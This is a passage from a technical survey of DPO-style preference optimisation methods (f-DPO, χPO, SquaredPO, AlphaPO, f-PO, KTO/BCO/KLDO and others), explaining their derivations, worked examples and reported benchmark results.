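They then compared reward models by how often each agreed with GPT-4o on 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers. The implicit reward agreed on 69.8%. A separate reward model trained on the same data agreed on 62.4%, and another trained on 555,000 preferences agreed on 65.6%. The implicit reward's lead of about four points over the latter is small for a sample of 500 pairs.

The result may not carry over to other models' answers. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit and explicit reward models on data unlike their training data. Across five such settings, the implicit reward was on average 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer, and 7% less accurate at worst. They recommend an explicit reward model for repeated rounds of DPO. The two findings are compatible, since an implicit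 reward may judge its own model's answers well and unfamiliar ones less well.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) also uses the implicit reward as a measuring tool. It takes the gap between the implicit rewards of two answers to estimate how difficult a pair is and to select training data. An advantage is that the reward always stays aligned with the policy, but a scorer built from the policy will tend to share the policy's mistakes. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) uses the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model to align models across languages.

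### Fitting the implicit reward to explicit scores

When a dataset has a numerical score for each answer, DPO has to reduce these scores to pairs. In *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) keep DPO's log-ratio but propose two losses that fit it to the scores directly.

InfoNCA takes K answers to one prompt and turns their scores into target probabilities proportional to exp(r/α), where α is a temperature. If A, B and C appear once each, with scores rising in steps of 1, and α = 1, the target probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The model's implicit rewards are turned into predicted probabilities in the same way, and training minimises the cross-entropy between the target and predicted probabilities. With two answers, as α approaches zero, the target probability of the higher-scoring answer approaches 1 and the loss approaches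 DPO's. Like DPO, InfoNCA determines the implicit rewards only up to an additive function of the prompt.

The other loss, NCA, also fixes the level of the implicit reward. It trains the model to decide whether a single answer came from the reward-tilted target or from the reference model. For C, the correct probability that it came from the target is 7.39/(2.79 + 7.39), or about 73%, which equals σ(0.97). The optimal implicit rewards are therefore −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each sampled answer gets an upward push weighted by its normalised exp(r/α), as in reward-weighted regression, and a downward push of weight 1/K. At the start of training, the net weights in the example are −0.24, −0.09 and +0.33, so NCA pushes poor answers down without pairing answers. However, the loss depends on Z(x) again, and NCA has to estimate it from the K answers.

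The InfoNCA and NCA losses were tested on 64,000 prompts with four answers each, which GPT-4 scored from 0 to 10. On MT-bench, a benchmark of conversations, DPO scored 7.34, InfoNCA 7.63 and NCA 7.52. When people compared answers, NCA won 59.4% of comparisons with DPO. But DPO trained on the best answer paired with each of the other three won 58.1% against standard DPO, so part of the gain comes from using all four answers.

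On a dataset of reasoning problems, the difference was much larger. The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks of reasoning, code and mathematics.

| Training | 7-billion-parameter model | Larger Mixtral 8×7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 24.5 | 56.3 |
| Then DPO | 25.5 | 50.1 |
| Then NCA | 35.7 | 57.9 |

These runs used ordinary preference pairs, so the scores cannot explain the gap. Chen, He and colleagues attribute the gap to NCA's control over the level of the implicit reward, which keeps the chosen answers, often the correct solutions, from becoming less likely.

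Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, use regression instead of classification. In each round, they sample two answers y and y′, score both, and minimise

( (1/η) [ log(π_θ(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − log(π_θ(y′|x)/π_t(y′|x)) ] − [ r(x,y) − r(x,y′) ] )²,

where π_t is the latest policy and 1/η plays the role of β. Z(x) cancels in the difference, as it does in DPO. For C against A, DPO has to infer a gap of 2 from how often judges choose C, while REBEL reads the gap from the scores. The squared loss also has a finite minimum for every pair, so one comparison per prompt does not push the gap towards infinity.

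If the regression is exact, each round multiplies the latest policy by exp(ηr) and normalises the result. This is the repeated exponential update under which the policy in the example collapses onto C, so REBEL does not by itself keep the model near its starting point. It is simpler than PPO because it needs neither a critic nor clipped updates. Gao and colleagues report that it beat both PPO and DPO on Reddit summaries with a model of 6.9 billion parameters. Unlike DPO, REBEL requires a reward that can score new samples, so the two methods had different information during training.

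Sahu and Wells adapt REBEL to preferences that shift between training and use. Their versions minimise the worst-case regression error over all data distributions within a chosen KL, chi-squared or Wasserstein distance of the training data. They report better results than earlier robust and non-robust methods on three alignment tasks. *DDO-RM* returns more directly to the reward-tilted approach. It scores a finite set of candidate answers with a reward model, computes an improved distribution over that set, and trains the policy to match it.

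## Changing the divergence in DPO, 2023 to 2026

DPO contains two divergences. The first is the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model, which determines the formula for the implicit reward. The second is the divergence between the preferences in the data and those the model predicts, which maximum likelihood minimises. Since 2023 researchers have replaced one or the other, often giving their methods nearly identical names. f-DPO replaces the KL penalty, which changes the policy that training aims for. f-PO keeps that penalty and replaces the maximum-likelihood fit, so with perfect training it should lead to the same policy as DPO.

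### Replacing the penalty: f-DPO

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, wanted models that gave more varied answers than DPO leaves. They replaced the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with a general f-divergence and maximised, for each prompt,

Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ_y π_ref(y|x) f(t(y)), where t(y) = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

The ratio t says how many times as likely an answer has become. The loss follows in three steps.

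1. Differentiate the objective with respect to π(y|x). The factor π_ref cancels the 1/π_ref inside t, which leaves r(x,y) − β f′(t(y)). At the optimum, as under the KL penalty, this must have the same value λ(x) for every answer with positive probability. The reward is therefore

   r(x,y) = β f′(t(y)) + λ(x).

2. Put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Both answers share the prompt, so λ(x) cancels, as β log Z(x) does in DPO.

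3. Replace the unknown optimal policy with the model π_θ and fit it by maximum likelihood:

   L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β f′(t(chosen)) − β f′(t(rejected)) ) ].

For f(t) = t log t, the derivative f′(t) is log t + 1. The constant cancels, and the result is DPO. Wang and colleagues first wrote the optimum with a normaliser Z(x) that multiplies t inside f′, where it would not cancel for most divergences. The additive λ(x) avoids this problem.

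In the three-answer example, DPO's policy at β = 1 is (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). The table lists the rewards that the same policy implies under other penalties. The α-divergences run from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1, which is the opposite of Kruszewski and colleagues' convention.

| Penalty | f′(t) | A | B | C | Gap A to B | Gap B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | log t | −1.03 | −0.03 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
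| Jensen-Shannon | log(2t/(1+t)) | −0.64 | −0.01 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 2(1 − 1/√t) | −1.34 | −0.03 | 0.77 | 1.32 | 0.80 |
| Forward KL | −1/t | −2.79 | −1.03 | −0.38 | 1.77 | 0.65 |

Changing the divergence changes the gaps between the implicit rewards, so these rewards are not equivalent. Under a forward KL penalty, the policy fits judges who prefer B to A 85% of the time and C to B 66% of the time, compared with 73% for both under reverse KL. If the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the best policy under forward KL is about (0.21, 0.22, 0.57). It keeps more probability on A than the best policy under reverse KL, because forward KL heavily penalises giving very low probability to answers the reference model gives. The implicit reward under forward KL is −β/t, where t is the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's. This reward is −β when the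 two probabilities are equal, falls without limit as the policy makes the answer rarer, and stays below 0 however likely the answer becomes.

The same β can hold the policy close to the reference model under one penalty and less close under another. With β = 1, the Jensen-Shannon penalty in the table gives the policy (0.06, 0.13, 0.81), which is much further from the reference model than DPO's policy. Comparisons between penalties at a fixed β therefore reflect differences in both the shape and the strength of the penalty.

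### What the 2023 experiments found

Wang and colleagues repeated the film-review task from the DPO paper with a GPT-2 model, using β = 0.1 for every penalty. f-DPO earned more reward than PPO at a given divergence from the reference model, although PPO had access to the true reward. PPO did particularly badly when they subtracted a forward KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty from the reward of each sample, because the penalty fluctuated so much that the value function was hard to learn. PPO improved when they moved the penalty into the loss.

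On Anthropic's dialogue data, they trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters and drew 25 answers to each test prompt.

| Penalty | Alignment accuracy (%) | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19 | 12.25 | 0.880 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.80 | 12.31 | 0.878 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77 | 12.85 | 0.849 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72 | 12.90 | 0.841 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42 | 12.98 | 0.839 |
| Forward KL | 54.30 | 13.01 | 0.834 |

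Higher entropy and lower Self-BLEU mean more variety. The pattern matches f-DPG's, with reverse KL best on alignment and forward KL best on diversity, but the greater diversity comes with a large loss of accuracy. If accuracy means the share of test pairs in which the model ranks the preferred answer higher, forward KL is barely above chance. Accuracy does not fall steadily between α = 0.3 and α = 0.7, so differences of two points may be noise, and the 0.4-point gap between reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon is too small to rank them. When GPT-4 compared answers on MT-bench, it favoured the Jensen-Shannon model over the reverse KL one, the opposite of their order on accuracy.

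Wang and colleagues also studied calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. OpenAI had reported that RLHF made GPT-4's calibration worse. Wang and colleagues proved that the expected calibration error of a fine-tuned model exceeds that of its reference model by at most the average over prompts of 2√(2·KL). In their runs, a larger β slowed the growth of the calibration error, as the theorem would suggest. But the bound is too loose to be very informative about real training, because calibration error cannot exceed 1 and the bound reaches 1 at a KL divergence of 0.125, which is tiny for whole answers.

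### Which penalties allow the derivation

Step 1 of the derivation covers only answers that have positive probability under the best policy. We cannot recover the reward of any other answer from the policy.

With a chi-squared penalty, f(t) = (t−1)², the f-DPO formula can give the wrong reward gap. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2, the reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β = 0.2. The best policy is then (0, 0.3, 0.7), and it would be the same if A's reward were 0.5 or −100. The formula gives a gap of 0.4 between A and B, but the true gap is 1. Total variation fails for a simpler reason, which is that f′ takes only the values −½ and ½, so the formula cannot express most gaps.

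Wang and colleagues restricted f-DPO to convex functions whose derivative is invertible and undefined at zero. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) showed that if f is smooth for t > 0 and f′(t) has a limit as t approaches zero, the f-DPO derivation works exactly when that limit is −∞. Reverse KL, forward KL and Jensen-Shannon meet this condition, but chi-squared and total variation do not, because their limits are −2 and −½.

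Whether an optimal policy can give an answer zero probability depends on the slope of f at zero. Suppose a policy gives an answer zero probability, and we move a small probability ε to it from another answer. The average reward changes in proportion to ε. If the slope of f at zero is infinitely steep, the penalty falls by much more than ε, so the move improves the objective and the original policy was not optimal. If the slope is finite, dropping the answer is optimal when the reward gap is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

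This argument doesn't require f to be convex. If f is nonconvex, every optimal policy still satisfies r = β f′(t) + λ(x), but so can other stationary points. A policy that fits the preferences perfectly may therefore not be optimal for the RLHF objective.

### Likelihood displacement

During DPO training, the probability of the chosen answers often falls along with that of the rejected ones. This likelihood displacement can occur because the loss depends only on the gap between the two. The displacement does no harm if the probability moves to answers as good as the chosen ones. But *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) shows that probability can also move to answers with the opposite meaning, so training a model to refuse unsafe requests can make it less likely to refuse.

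This happens mainly when the chosen and rejected answers are similar. Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, give a condition for one training pair that makes the mechanism clear. Under DPO, a small training step raises the chosen answer's probability only if

∇log π(chosen) · ∇log π(rejected) ≤ ‖∇log π(chosen)‖².

If the preferred and rejected answers share most of their internal features, lowering the probability of the rejected answer also lowers that of the preferred one, and this effect can exceed the direct increase from training. *Unintentional Unalignment* scores this similarity using the model's hidden embeddings and reports that removing the highest-scoring pairs from the data prevented the loss of refusals.

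Pipano and colleagues trace displacement to the penalty. They note that the f-DPO derivation compares only the two answers in a pair, so the same loss also follows from a different objective, in which the penalty covers only answers that appear in the dataset. That objective does not penalise moving probability to an unlabelled answer.

KL makes this worse, because t log t reaches its minimum at t = 1/e, not at t = 1. Over all answers the penalty is still lowest when nothing changes, since probabilities must add up to one, but over a few labelled answers it is lowest when each falls to 37% of its starting probability. Pipano and colleagues prove that if some unlabelled answer has a reward at least as high as every labelled one, the best policy for this objective lowers every labelled answer to at most c times its starting probability, where f is lowest at c ≤ 1. The assumption about the unlabelled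 answer is easy to meet with two labelled answers per prompt and an enormous number of unlabelled ones. Pipano and colleagues call a function displacement-resistant if its minimum lies at 1 or above.

Suppose the three-answer dataset compares only A and B, so the best answer, C, never appears. The table below gives the optimal policies for the restricted objective with β = 1. The functions in the last two rows come from methods described later.

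| f(t) | Lowest at t = | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| t log t (DPO) | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| ½(t−1)² + t log t (χPO) | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| ½(log t)² (SquaredPO) | 1 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

DPO's policy here has the same loss on the A–B pair as the reward-tilted target. In this example C should get the extra probability, but in practice the data contain no information about C, and C could be nonsense.

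The theorem describes optimal policies for an objective that shares DPO's loss. It does not show that gradient descent moves towards them, and Pipano and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse training dynamics. They proved that resistance to displacement, as they define it, is necessary but did not prove that it is sufficient.

### SquaredPO

Pipano and colleagues chose f(t) = ½(log t)², which is nonconvex, has an infinitely steep slope at zero and is lowest at t = 1. Its implicit reward is

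β f′(t) = β (log t)/t.

This is DPO's implicit reward with β divided by t. When an answer loses probability, t falls and the effective β for that answer rises, so the penalty pulls harder towards the reference model. When an answer gains probability, the reward (log t)/t rises until t = e, about 2.7, and then declines, so the loss discourages raising any chosen answer's probability beyond about 2.7 times its starting value.

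They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs (passes through the data). GPT-4 then compared each trained model's summaries with those of the starting model on 512 validation examples. The table gives the trained models' win rates in per cent.

| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 50.6 | 48.9 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 48.3 | 34.7 |

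DPO's collapse is large compared with the margin of error, which is about one point. Long training did not harm SquaredPO, but no method did appreciably better than the starting model. After one epoch, the three were almost level on general benchmarks too, with length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 29.2% for SquaredPO, 29.3% for χPO and 29.6% for DPO.

Displacement was clearly smaller under SquaredPO than under DPO. Chosen answers still lost probability, but the extreme drops disappeared. Among chosen answers whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model and a different dataset, the figures were 35.6% for DPO and 1.6% for SquaredPO.

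Every method used β = 0.01, a standard setting for DPO, and this complicates the comparison. At that value, DPO must multiply the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by e¹⁰⁰ to create a reward gap of 1. SquaredPO creates the same gap if the chosen answer's probability stays fixed and the rejected one's falls to about 3% of its starting value. Some of SquaredPO's stability may therefore come from its loss flattening after a much smaller change in the policy. A comparison with DPO at larger values of β would separate this effect from the effect of moving the minimum.

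### The case for chi-squared penalties

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) studied the penalty because of a different problem, over-optimisation of the learned reward. They asked whether this happens because the preference data lack the necessary information or because existing algorithms use the data badly. Research on offline reinforcement learning suggested the latter. Theory in that field supports pessimism, meaning that a learner should distrust its reward estimates for actions the data rarely cover.

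The theory measures coverage by the average of π/π_ref over the policy's own answers. This coefficient is 1 for the reference model and large for a policy that favours answers the data seldom contain. In the three-answer example, it is 1.75 for the reward-tilted target and 5 for a policy that always answers C. In the best kind of guarantee, the amount of data an algorithm needs to compete with a given policy depends only on that policy's coverage. An algorithm with this guarantee finds the best policy the data cover well and never does much worse than the reference model. Without pessimism, the amount of data needed usually depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. Huang and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, for a simplified class of policies, PPO and DPO have only this weaker kind of guarantee.

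The coverage coefficient equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, E_ref[(t−1)²], where t = π/π_ref. A chi-squared penalty therefore penalises poor coverage directly, while KL depends only on the logarithm of t. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives 20 points to a garbled answer that has a one-in-a-million chance under π_ref, and 0 to everything else. Raising that answer's probability to 10% adds 2 points of learned reward. At β = 1 the KL penalty for this change is about 1.06, so the regularised objective still rises. The chi-squared penalty, E_ref[½(t−1)²], is about 5,000, so the objective falls sharply.

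DPO's derivation fails for a pure chi-squared penalty because the slope of (t−1)² is finite at zero. Huang and colleagues solve this by adding the KL penalty back, which gives f(t) = ½(t−1)² + t log t and an implicit reward of β(t + log t), up to a constant. Their method, χPO, is a one-line change to DPO's code. The logarithm dominates for answers that become rarer and keeps their probability above zero, while the linear term dominates for answers that become much more likely. At β = 1, an answer whose implicit reward rises by 10 becomes about 9 times as likely under χPO and 22,000 times as likely under DPO.

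Huang and colleagues prove that χPO has the stronger guarantee under the Bradley-Terry model when both answers in each pair come from π_ref, a condition that many public datasets don't meet. They also show that adding a fine-tuning loss to DPO, a popular remedy for over-optimisation, does not achieve this guarantee without unrealistic assumptions about the set of policies. For general preferences, which can be circular, they prove that no algorithm can achieve it. In tests by Pipano and colleagues, χPO's win rate fell by about 3 points over four epochs, while DPO's fell by 17. This result fits both theories, since χPO penalises poor coverage more than DPO does and the minimum of its f is nearer to 1.

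### Reward shape without a reference model

Wang and colleagues found no α-divergence that aligned models better than DPO. Gupta and colleagues took the same family of reward curves and obtained an improvement by changing what goes into them. AlphaPO drops the reference model and works with the average probability per token, p̄ = π(y|x)^(1/length). Its reward is

r(x,y) = β(1 − p̄^(−α))/α.

As α approaches zero, the AlphaPO reward becomes β log p̄, the reward in SimPO. SimPO, a popular 2024 method, also omits the reference model and requires the chosen answer's reward to exceed the rejected answer's by a fixed margin. AlphaPO's reward has the same shape as f-DPO's, but it is not derived from an RLHF objective with a penalty for leaving π_ref, so α can take any value, including negative ones.

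Gupta and colleagues generated five answers per prompt from the model being trained, ranked them with a reward model and trained on the best and worst. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent, with the reward model in brackets.

| Training | Llama 3 8B (PairRM) | Llama 3 8B (ArmoRM) | Gemma 2 9B (ArmoRM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 39.2 | 47.2 | 67.8 |
| SimPO | 42.1 | 51.7 | 73.7 |
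| AlphaPO | 45.4 | 53.0 | 74.1 |

On Mistral 7B, AlphaPO reached 33.0%, compared with 22.0% for DPO. A small positive α worked best. On Gemma, the gain over SimPO was negligible, and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, AlphaPO scored 57.7%, below DPO's 60.7%. For Llama, switching from PairRM to ArmoRM labels raised DPO's score by 8 points, more than any change of reward shape did with the same labels.

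The curve also controls displacement, the drop in the chosen answers' probability. Displacement was largest for values of α near zero. It was smaller for large positive or negative values because their gradient vanishes once a pair has a clear margin. The best α allowed more displacement than some others. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount can help a model generalise, which weakens the case for judging a penalty by displacement alone.

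### Replacing the fit: f-PO and DMPO

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *f-PO*, leave the KL penalty in place and treat preference training as f-DPG treats its tasks, by minimising a chosen divergence between the model and a target. The target is the reward-tilted one. For pairs, they reduce the problem to two-way distributions. Let p be the probability that the model's implicit reward assigns to the observed preference, p = σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected)). The label supplies a target of 1 − ε for that preference and ε for the reverse, where ε is a small smoothing constant. The loss is

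L = (1−ε) f(p/(1−ε)) + ε f((1−p)/ε).

With f(u) = −log u and ε near zero, the loss reduces to −log p, which is the DPO loss. With f(u) = u log u, it is the loss of EXO, another 2024 method. DPO therefore uses reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), to penalise divergence from the reference model, but forward KL, KL(target‖model), to fit the target. Han and colleagues call DPO's fit "reverse KL" because they write the model first in every divergence, and they warn in a footnote that this differs from other papers.

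Their best variant used an α-divergence and had a length-controlled win rate of 45.3% on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3 8B. They argue that the choice of f should depend on how the designer wants the trained distribution to behave, whereas the loss functions in earlier DPO variants were chosen by trial and error.

The justification weakens when the method goes from many scored answers to one labelled pair. With unlimited scored answers to each prompt, the full objective equals the f-divergence to the target, so every f leads to the same ideal policy. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) shows that the simplified loss for labelled pairs does not keep that optimum in general. For C against A in the running example, DPO's loss is lowest at p = 0.88, the share of judgements that favour C. With f(u) = u log u, the loss is lowest at

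p = σ(0.76 · log((1−ε)/ε)),

which is 84% for ε = 0.1, 97% for ε = 0.01 and 99.5% for ε = 0.001. The smoothing constant, which Han and colleagues introduced to avoid numerical trouble, then decides how strongly the model believes in the preference.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, apply the same change to image generators. They prove that Diffusion-DPO, the standard adaptation of DPO to these models, approximately minimises a forward KL divergence to the target. Their method, DMPO, minimises reverse KL instead, using the pairwise loss with f(u) = u log u at each stage of image generation. They hoped this would make the model concentrate on the images people like most. In a toy problem with 60% of the preferred points in one cluster and 40% in another, Diffusion-DPO spread its samples out, while DMPO concentrated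 them on the larger cluster.

They trained on 851,293 pairs of images. The table shows average scores from ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences, on one set of test prompts.

| Training | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.50 | 0.58 | – |
| DPO | 0.08 | 0.76 | 1.22 |
| DMPO | 0.54 | 0.86 | 1.25 |

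DMPO's lead over DPO is large on the oldest model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and almost gone on the newest. Human raters also preferred DMPO's images on Stable Diffusion 1.5. But plain fine-tuning recovers most of the same gain on that model, so the lead there reflects Diffusion-DPO's weakness more than the benefit of reverse KL. Li and colleagues report that DMPO improves on the base model on every automatic metric, but in their results the aesthetic score of Stable Diffusion XL falls slightly on one test set.

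### Dropping the Bradley-Terry curve

All of these losses use the logistic function σ to turn a reward gap into a probability. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) drops that assumption but keeps f-DPO's formula for the reward. The probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ becomes Ψ(f′(t(y₁)) − f′(t(y₂))), where Ψ is an unknown increasing function learned along with the policy. Econometricians call this a single-index model, because the probability depends on the prompt and the answers only through one number, the difference inside Ψ.

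Assuming the wrong preference curve can seriously distort the inferred rewards. Suppose half the judgements follow a steep logistic curve shifted one way and half follow the same curve shifted the other way, giving ½σ(4(u − 1.5)) + ½σ(4(u + 1.5)), where u is the reward gap. A gap of 1 then produces a preference of only 56%, and a gap of 2 produces 94%. Under Bradley-Terry, those percentages correspond to gaps of 0.24 and 2.76. In the example, B would appear 0.24 better than A, C 0.24 better than B, and C 2.76 better than A. No rewards fit all three gaps, so DPO would learn a compromise.

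Because Ψ can be stretched, the data determine the rewards only up to a positive scale factor. Kallus fixes the scale by choosing a limit on the divergence from the reference model and adjusting the temperature after training until the policy meets that limit. The theory requires f′ to tend to −∞ at zero, as does the result of Pipano and colleagues.

Of the three training methods, PSPO alternates between improving the policy and finding the increasing curve that best fits the labels. OSPO estimates the curve by averaging the labels of comparisons with similar reward gaps, in a way that keeps small errors in the curve from affecting the policy much. RSPO ranks comparisons against one another, so it doesn't need to estimate a curve. Its practical version replaces DPO's loss on each pair with a loss on the sum of the implicit reward gaps of two pairs, so a clear preference can help the policy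 learn from an uncertain one.

Kallus tested these methods on artificial problems with ten possible answers and 1,000 preference pairs, repeated 1,000 times. All the methods did well when the true curve was logistic. As the two halves of the curve moved apart, DPO got worse and OSPO remained the best. PSPO was steady but weaker, and RSPO, whose practical loss is itself logistic, held up only under mild departures from the logistic curve. In a test with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 5,000 prompts, DPO also got worse as the curve departed from the logistic, while OSPO and PSPO became noisier and RSPO was the most stable alternative.

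That experiment had four runs per setting, and Kallus presents it as a proof of concept. The labels came from a reward model and a curve that Kallus chose, so the tests do not measure how far human judgements depart from the logistic curve. Like the Bradley-Terry model, the approach assumes that everybody shares one reward and that the same curve applies to every prompt, so circular preferences violate its assumptions too.

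## Preference fitting as measuring the distance between good and bad answers, 2025 to 2026

f-DPO and f-PO use an f-divergence to measure how far the policy is from its reference model or its target. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, applied it to the preference data. They argue that several preference losses estimate how far the distribution of aligned answers (safe or preferred) lies from that of unaligned answers (harmful or less preferred).

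The idea that preference fitting measures the distance between good and bad answers was meant to explain a pattern researchers had noticed while studying jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. In a safety-trained model, the internal activations for harmful and harmless prompts form separate clusters, while in a base model the clusters overlap.

### Measuring a divergence with a scoring function

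Good answers have distribution p₊ and bad answers p₋, and E₊ and E₋ are averages over each. Computing the f-divergence between them, E₋[f(p₊/p₋)], requires the probability of each answer under both distributions, but a developer has only samples of answers that people marked as good or bad. The variational form of the divergence replaces the unknown ratio with a search for the best scoring function.

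The search uses the convex conjugate of f,

f*(s) = the maximum over t > 0 of s·t − f(t).

f*(s) is the greatest height of the line y = st above the curve y = f(t). For KL, where f(t) = t log t, the maximum is at t = e^(s−1), and f*(s) is also e^(s−1). The variational form follows in three steps.

1. Because f*(s) is a maximum, f(t) ≥ s·t − f*(s) for every s and t. The two sides are equal when s = f′(t).

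2. Give every answer y a score T(y). Put s = T(y) and t = p₊(y)/p₋(y), and multiply by p₋(y):

   p₋(y) f(p₊(y)/p₋(y)) ≥ p₊(y) T(y) − p₋(y) f*(T(y)).

3. Add this up over all answers:

   D_f(p₊‖p₋) ≥ E₊[T] − E₋[f*(T)].

The two sides are equal when T = f′(p₊/p₋), so the divergence is the maximum of the right-hand side over all scoring functions T. Samples are enough to estimate both averages on that side.

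Suppose a harmful prompt can be answered in two ways, by refusing or complying. Refusals make up 75% of aligned answers and 25% of unaligned ones. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.75 log 3 + 0.25 log(1/3), or 0.55. The table compares four scoring functions.

| Score for refusing, complying | E₊[T] | E₋[f*(T)] | Estimate of the KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
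| 2, 0 | 1.50 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| 2.10, −0.10 | 1.55 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 3, −1 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 0.05 |

The estimate is zero when the scores do not distinguish the answers. It is highest when the scores are 1 + log 3 and 1 − log 3, and more extreme scores lower it.

### The implicit reward as the score

Haldar, Wang and colleagues use DPO's implicit reward, r̂ = β log(π_θ/π_ref), to produce the score. Their general loss is

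L(θ) = −E₊[g(r̂)] + E₋[f*(g(r̂))],

where g is an increasing function that converts the implicit reward into a permitted score. Some divergences restrict the scores, and total variation, for instance, allows only values between −½ and ½. If r̂ could be any function, g(r̂) could be any permitted score, and the minimum of L would be −D_f(p₊‖p₋). The first version of the paper omits the minus sign.

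The divergence depends only on the data, so training does not push the two distributions apart. The policy changes because it is part of the score, and the best score depends on the ratio R = p₊/p₋. Solving g(r̂) = f′(R) for the policy gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( g⁻¹(f′(R(x,y))) / β ).

This is the reward-tilted target with a reward computed from R, so nobody has to supply one. An answer gains probability if it is relatively more common among the aligned answers.

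### KTO, BCO and KLDO

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) and the binary classifier optimiser (BCO), both from 2024, already had losses of this kind. Haldar, Wang and colleagues added a third, the KL divergence optimiser (KLDO).

| Method | Loss | Minimum | Refuse-or-comply example |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | E₊[1 − σ(r̂ − z₀)] + E₋[σ(r̂ − z₀)] | 1 − total variation | 0.50 |
| BCO | −E₊[log σ(r̂ − δ)] − E₋[log σ(δ − r̂)] | log 4 − Jensen-Shannon | 1.12 |
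| KLDO | −E₊[r̂] + log E₋[exp(r̂)] | −KL(p₊‖p₋) | −0.55 |

KTO's loss equals 1 minus the gap between the average of σ(r̂ − z₀) over aligned answers and its average over unaligned ones. Since σ lies between 0 and 1, this gap can't exceed the total variation distance between the distributions of aligned and unaligned answers. The reference level z₀ is β times an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model.

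BCO uses the loss of a classifier that predicts whether an answer is aligned. The better a classifier can separate aligned and unaligned answers, the larger the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them. The constant δ is the midpoint between the average implicit rewards of aligned and unaligned answers.

KLDO uses an older formula for the KL divergence, obtained by adding the best possible constant to the scores in the general form. Its gradient weights each unaligned answer in proportion to exp(r̂), so it pushes down hardest on the unaligned answers that the policy still favours. The formula takes the logarithm of an average, so small batches bias the gradient. Haldar, Wang and colleagues reduce this bias with a moving average.

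Unlike DPO, KTO, BCO and KLDO need only single answers labelled good or bad, so a thumbs-up button provides enough feedback. Under BCO and KLDO, the ideal policy is proportional to π_ref R^(1/β). If the reference model in the refuse-or-comply example refuses half the time, then at β = 1 the trained model refuses 90% of the time, more often than the aligned answers do. KTO's ideal policy depends only on whether R is above or below 1, and it gives zero probability to any answer that is more common among the unaligned answers than the aligned ones.

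Developers can also split preference pairs into single answers, but this loses information. In the three-answer example, the chosen answers follow a distribution of about (0.35, 0.34, 0.30) and the rejected ones (0.65, 0.26, 0.10). KLDO at β = 1 would then learn the policy (0.21, 0.30, 0.49), with reward gaps of 0.88 and 0.87 between neighbouring answers. DPO recovers the true gaps of 1 and the policy (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). Half of A's comparisons are against another A, with the winner picked at random. These pairs don't affect DPO's training, but after splitting they make A look better than it is.

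### Where DPO fits

The 2025 theorem also gives a lower bound on DPO's loss, but this bound is uninformative because it is a negative multiple of the total variation distance and DPO's loss is never negative.

Haldar, Wang and colleagues treated DPO's loss as the definition of a new divergence, for which they found no closed form. They computed it for two bell curves set further and further apart, and it levelled off sooner than total variation, Jensen-Shannon or KL. From this they predicted that DPO would be weaker at safety training.

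DPO's minimum loss has a closed form when the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws. Given two answers in unknown order, the probability that y₁ is the chosen one is σ(log R(y₁) − log R(y₂)) by Bayes' rule, so the best score is log R, as in BCO and KLDO. The minimum loss is then log 2 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence (with its usual factor of ½) between the ordered pair (chosen, rejected) and the same pair reversed. In the refuse-or-comply example, this minimum is 0.46. The answers in real preference pairs are not independent, because the label depends on both, and this dependence lets DPO recover the correct gaps in the three-answer example.

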